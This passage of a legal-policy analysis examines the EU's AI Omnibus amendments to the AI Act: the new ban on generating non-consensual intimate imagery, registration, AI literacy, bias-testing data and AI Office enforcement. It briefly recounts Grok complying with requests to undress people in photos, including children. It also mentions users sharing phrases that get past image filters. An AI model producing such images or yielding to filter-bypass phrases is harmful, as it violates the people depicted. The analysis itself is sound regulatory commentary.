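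The opposite concern is that people lose protection when products leave the AI Act. A patient cannot easily tell whether a diagnostic system works badly for people like them, and a worker cannot inspect the software that is supposed to stop a blade. This is a good argument against Parliament's original plan to move everything at once. For machinery, the legislators require the Commission to match the AI Act's protection by a fixed date, which recital 42 presents as a way to "avoid a legal gap". That works only if the Commission meets the date. It would have been safer to keep machinery in Section A until the new machinery rules applied.

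KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, noted after the law's publication in July that the machinery amendment had come at short notice and had long been contentious. The European Commission had not yet written the machinery requirements at that point. Parliament and the Council have two months to object to them, or four if either asks for more time, so the Commission would need to adopt them by the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the August date.

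## Bans, duties and supervision: what the legislators added, kept and changed

Parliament and the Council also added a ban the Commission had not proposed, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, which was also the deadline for older image generators to start marking their output.

### How the ban got into the package

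Around the turn of the year, users of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot on the social network X, asked it to undress people in photographs, mostly women and sometimes children, and it often complied. Pisonero Hernández links the ban to this scandal. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) also credits angry regulators and a coalition of 57 members of Parliament. The AI Omnibus was a convenient place to add the ban because it already amended the AI Act and had to pass by August.

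On 11 March, centre-right and centre-left members of Parliament agreed on a ban, and the Council included one in its mandate two days later. Some governments had already backed the idea. In comments that the Council of the EU (2026) collected from member states in late February, Ireland supported a ban but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences.

The ban was difficult to draft because almost any good image generator can produce a nude picture of a real person without safeguards. Banning every system with that ability would cover most of the market, while banning only apps that advertise it would miss general-purpose chatbots like Grok, which caused the scandal.

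Both mandates dealt with this by exempting systems with effective safeguards, according to Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Council's text also expressly covered child sexual abuse material. Parliament's ban applied to images and videos, and Parliament's summary of its mandate describes the exemption as applying to the system itself. Read literally, that exemption would also have protected a business that deliberately bypassed a system's safeguards.

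### What the ban covers

The adopted text has separate tests for suppliers and users of a system. It covers realistic images, videos, audio and similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. For child sexual abuse material, it uses the definitions in EU criminal law and exempts people who have a legal defence, such as police investigators or experts testing a system's safeguards.

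Under Article 5(1a), a provider breaks the ban by putting a system on the market in either of two cases:

- Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
- Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material, whether or not the system has safeguards. A marketing agency that uses a badly protected image generator to draw furniture does not break the ban, even if the provider should never have sold the generator. The agency would break it by tricking a well-protected generator into undressing a celebrity.

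A typical "nudifier" app, which turns a photo of anyone into a nude image, fails the provider's test because of its purpose. Its provider could comply only by making sure that the person in the photo consents. In recital 12, Parliament and the Council call for reliable ways to collect and demonstrate that consent. Having the user tick a box marked "I have permission" would probably not be enough.

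The ban does not apply to a general image generator with working safeguards. Its provider might remove sexual images from the training data, train the model to refuse requests for prohibited material and filter the output. These measures have to match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A single chance result does not make the system illegal, because the ban only applies if the result is reproducible. But if users start sharing a phrase that reliably gets past the filter, the provider has to respond.

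A shop's try-on tool, which shows customers in clothes they might buy, is outside the ban, even for swimwear, as long as it does not expose intimate parts. If it does, for instance under transparent fabric, the shop needs the explicit consent of the person shown. Providers of such tools should also plan for customers uploading photos of other people.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are harder to judge. If a user has to retrain the model to remove its safeguards, that is probably a significant technical modification, and the provider is not responsible for the result, but deleting one line of code probably doesn't qualify. Under the recital, which corrective measures are reasonable can depend on the provider's release strategy. This helps open-source developers but leaves the authorities a lot of discretion.

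### Where the ban is weak

The ban on use has a large gap because it applies only to deployers, and only professional users count as deployers. A teenager who uses an app at home to make a fake nude image of a classmate does not break this ban, although the app's provider may. Dealing with the teenager is left to criminal law, which makes some sense because prosecutors already pursue individuals and the AI Act is mainly a law about products. But the ban's success then depends on stopping the supply of these apps, many of which come from small and obscure companies.

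The fines are poorly suited to such companies. The AI Act caps fines for breaking a ban at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized enterprises the lower figure applies. A nudifier company with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €140,000. The Commission wanted to extend the lower ceiling to small mid-caps for every type of fine. Parliament and the Council extended it only for lesser breaches, so a small mid-cap that breaks a ban can still face a fine of €35 million. For the smallest companies, an order to take the app off the market is probably a bigger threat than the fine.

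The ban is a useful addition, although it partly overlaps with existing criminal law and has little to do with simplifying the AI Act. Criminal law usually applies after the harm has occurred, to the person who made or shared the image, whereas the ban requires the company behind the tool to prevent that harm.

### Registering systems that are "not high-risk"

The Commission also wanted to loosen three existing duties. The EU's data protection authorities objected to parts of all three changes in a joint opinion of 20 January 2026. The opinion came from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions.

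One of these duties concerns systems that perform only minor tasks in a sensitive area, such as software that converts CVs into a common format before a recruiter reads them. Article 6(3) of the AI Act allows the provider to conclude, without any authority's approval, that such a system is not high-risk. In return, the original Act required the provider to document its reasoning and register the system in a public EU database.

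The Commission proposed keeping the documentation requirement but dropping registration, which it called a disproportionate burden for systems that pose no significant risk. National authorities could still have asked for the documentation, but only for systems they knew existed. The data protection authorities advised against the change because it would reduce accountability and encourage providers to claim the exemption too readily.

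A Council draft of 12 February restored registration but required less information, and Parliament's committees adopted almost the same wording. Both texts described registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. The final law follows them, removing from the registration form the short summary of why the system is not high-risk and the list of member states where it is available. The provider must still name the legal condition it relies on.

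The data protection authorities therefore got most of what they wanted, but the deleted summary was probably the most useful part of the entry for a journalist or a rejected job applicant. Removing it saves providers very little work, since they still have to record their reasons in their own files. The registration duty will have little practical effect before December 2027, when the classification rules it depends on start to apply.

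### AI literacy

Since February 2025, providers and deployers have had to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy. The duty covers AI systems of every risk level. The Commission argued that one rule for all companies did not work and was especially burdensome for small ones. It proposed that the Commission and member states instead "encourage" companies to train their staff, which would have left companies with no general duty.

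The Council's February draft kept this approach. It added recommendations from the European Artificial Intelligence Board, in which the member states are represented, and stressed that separate training duties for high-risk systems would remain. The Council's March mandate largely maintained the Commission's overall proposal, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Parliament wanted to soften the companies' duty rather than remove it. The data protection authorities had gone further, asking for the existing duty to stay and for any new public task to be added to it.

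Parliament largely won on AI literacy. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking into account what their staff already know and the people on whom they use the system. The Commission and member states must help, and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. But the amended Article 4 states that companies need not guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual.

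Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot to answer patients' questions about appointments and gives its receptionists an hour of training. Under the old wording, an authority could have asked whether the receptionists knew enough afterwards to spot the chatbot's mistakes. Now it can ask only whether the training was a suitable measure for these people and this use. The difference is fairly small, because the old duty was also limited to what a company could reasonably do. The Commission's version would have changed much more, since a hospital that offered no training at all would have complied.

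### Sensitive data for detecting bias

Testing whether an AI system treats an ethnic minority unfairly usually requires knowing which people in the data belong to that minority. EU data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion, sexual orientation and other sensitive subjects. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, who could use such data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias.

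The Commission wanted to extend the exception to deployers and to all other AI systems and models. It also wanted to lower the standard from "strictly necessary" to "necessary" for high-risk providers, and to "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else. The data protection authorities accepted that bias can also arise outside high-risk systems, but asked the legislators to restore strict necessity and limit the wider exception to cases where bias could do serious harm.

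Parliament and the Council, in its February draft, both accepted the extension but restored the stricter standard, and the final law does the same in a new Article 4a. For the newly included companies and authorities, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article closely follows the data protection authorities' advice, but does not require the harm to be serious in every case.

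The legislators give the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits. A city that suspects its tool of disadvantaging an ethnic minority would have to go through several steps:

1. It checks whether synthetic or anonymised data would reveal the bias. If so, it may not use the sensitive data.
2. It replaces names with codes or takes similar measures, limits who can see the data, and documents access.
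3. It records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.
4. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.

It also may not pass the data to other parties or give them access. This condition protects applicants, but read strictly, it could prevent a small city with no statisticians of its own from hiring an outside auditor, who might be the only person able to do the test properly.

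The wider exception is a reasonable compromise. Without it, a deployer could be liable for discrimination but have no legal way to look for it. It risks more organisations holding sensitive data about more people, often for systems that do limited harm. Article 4a creates no duty to look for bias in these other systems, so the organisations with the most to hide can choose not to check.

### Which systems the AI Office supervises

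Under the AI Act, national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale follow the rules, supervise most AI systems. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The amended Article 75 also makes the Office solely responsible for AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. It has the same exclusive role for AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

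The legislators extended the Commission's proposal to cover a company's whole corporate group. Otherwise, a company could have changed its supervisor by putting the model and the chatbot in separate subsidiaries.

Inside Privacy reports that both mandates added exceptions that leave some AI systems under the supervision of national authorities instead of the AI Office. The final exceptions cover AI in products under the Annex I safety laws, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions. They apply only to systems that the AI Office would otherwise supervise because of their underlying model, and not to AI in very large platforms. The European Data Protection Supervisor remains responsible for AI that the EU's own institutions use.

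| Example | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| A chatbot built on its developer's own general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A recruitment tool that a start-up builds on another company's model | National authority |
| A recruitment tool sold by the company that developed its model | AI Office for the seller, national authority for an outside employer using it |
| An image generator built into a very large social network | AI Office |
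| A medical scanner that uses its manufacturer's own general-purpose model | National authority |

The AI Office will therefore enforce the new ban against Grok, while a national authority will enforce it against a small nudifier app that runs on someone else's open-weight model.

### Inspections and fines

The Commission wanted to define the AI Office's enforcement powers later, in an implementing act, and Parliament's committees accepted this. The final law sets out the main powers itself, in Articles 75a to 75d. This is an improvement, because powers to search offices and impose large fines should not depend on rules that the Commission writes for its own staff.

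The AI Office can demand information and access to an AI system, and order a company to preserve documents. Its inspectors can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive but may not reconsider whether the investigation is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review the legality of the AI Office's decision.

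Before finding a breach, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings. The company can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding instead of continuing the case. Otherwise, the AI Office can order changes, withdraw the system from the market and impose fines. Fines for most breaches are capped at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with a higher cap for breaches of the bans. A company that ignores an order also risks a periodic penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. The AI Office must publish its decisions on breaches and commitments.

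### Central or national supervision

The main argument for central supervision is that the AI Office already examines the models. If a chatbot gives dangerous answers, the cause may be the model or the way the company built the chatbot around it, and one authority can investigate both. The Commission also supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act. Companies deal with one authority instead of 27, and a small member state does not have to find enough experts to supervise Google by itself.

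National authorities are closer to the people affected, work in their languages and often know the sector better. A labour inspectorate probably understands recruitment better than an office in Brussels that specialises in large models. The exceptions for infrastructure, courts and finance reflect such expertise, but employment and education have no exception. The case for central supervision is therefore strong for chatbots and platforms, but weaker for specialised tools that come from a model developer.

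Exclusive responsibility also means that nobody else can step in if the AI Office does nothing. Parliament wanted to let the authority in a very large platform's home country act where the Commission had not opened proceedings for the same breach, but the final law leaves this out. A national authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request to look into a suspected breach, and the AI Office then has four months to either announce that it will use its powers or explain why it won't.

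Whether it can handle many such requests depends on its staff. The Commission planned for only 38 additional people before the legislators added the new ban and extended supervision to whole corporate groups. The exceptions will remove some of the work. The Commission expected national governments to save money in return, but those savings do not automatically pay for staff in Brussels.

Parliament insisted that the AI Office get adequate resources, and Article 64(3) of the final law promises them. But the promise is "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the Office still has to compete for money in the EU's annual budget. If it does not get enough, it may have to turn down well-founded requests for lack of staff, and the national authorities that sent them will have no power to open cases themselves.
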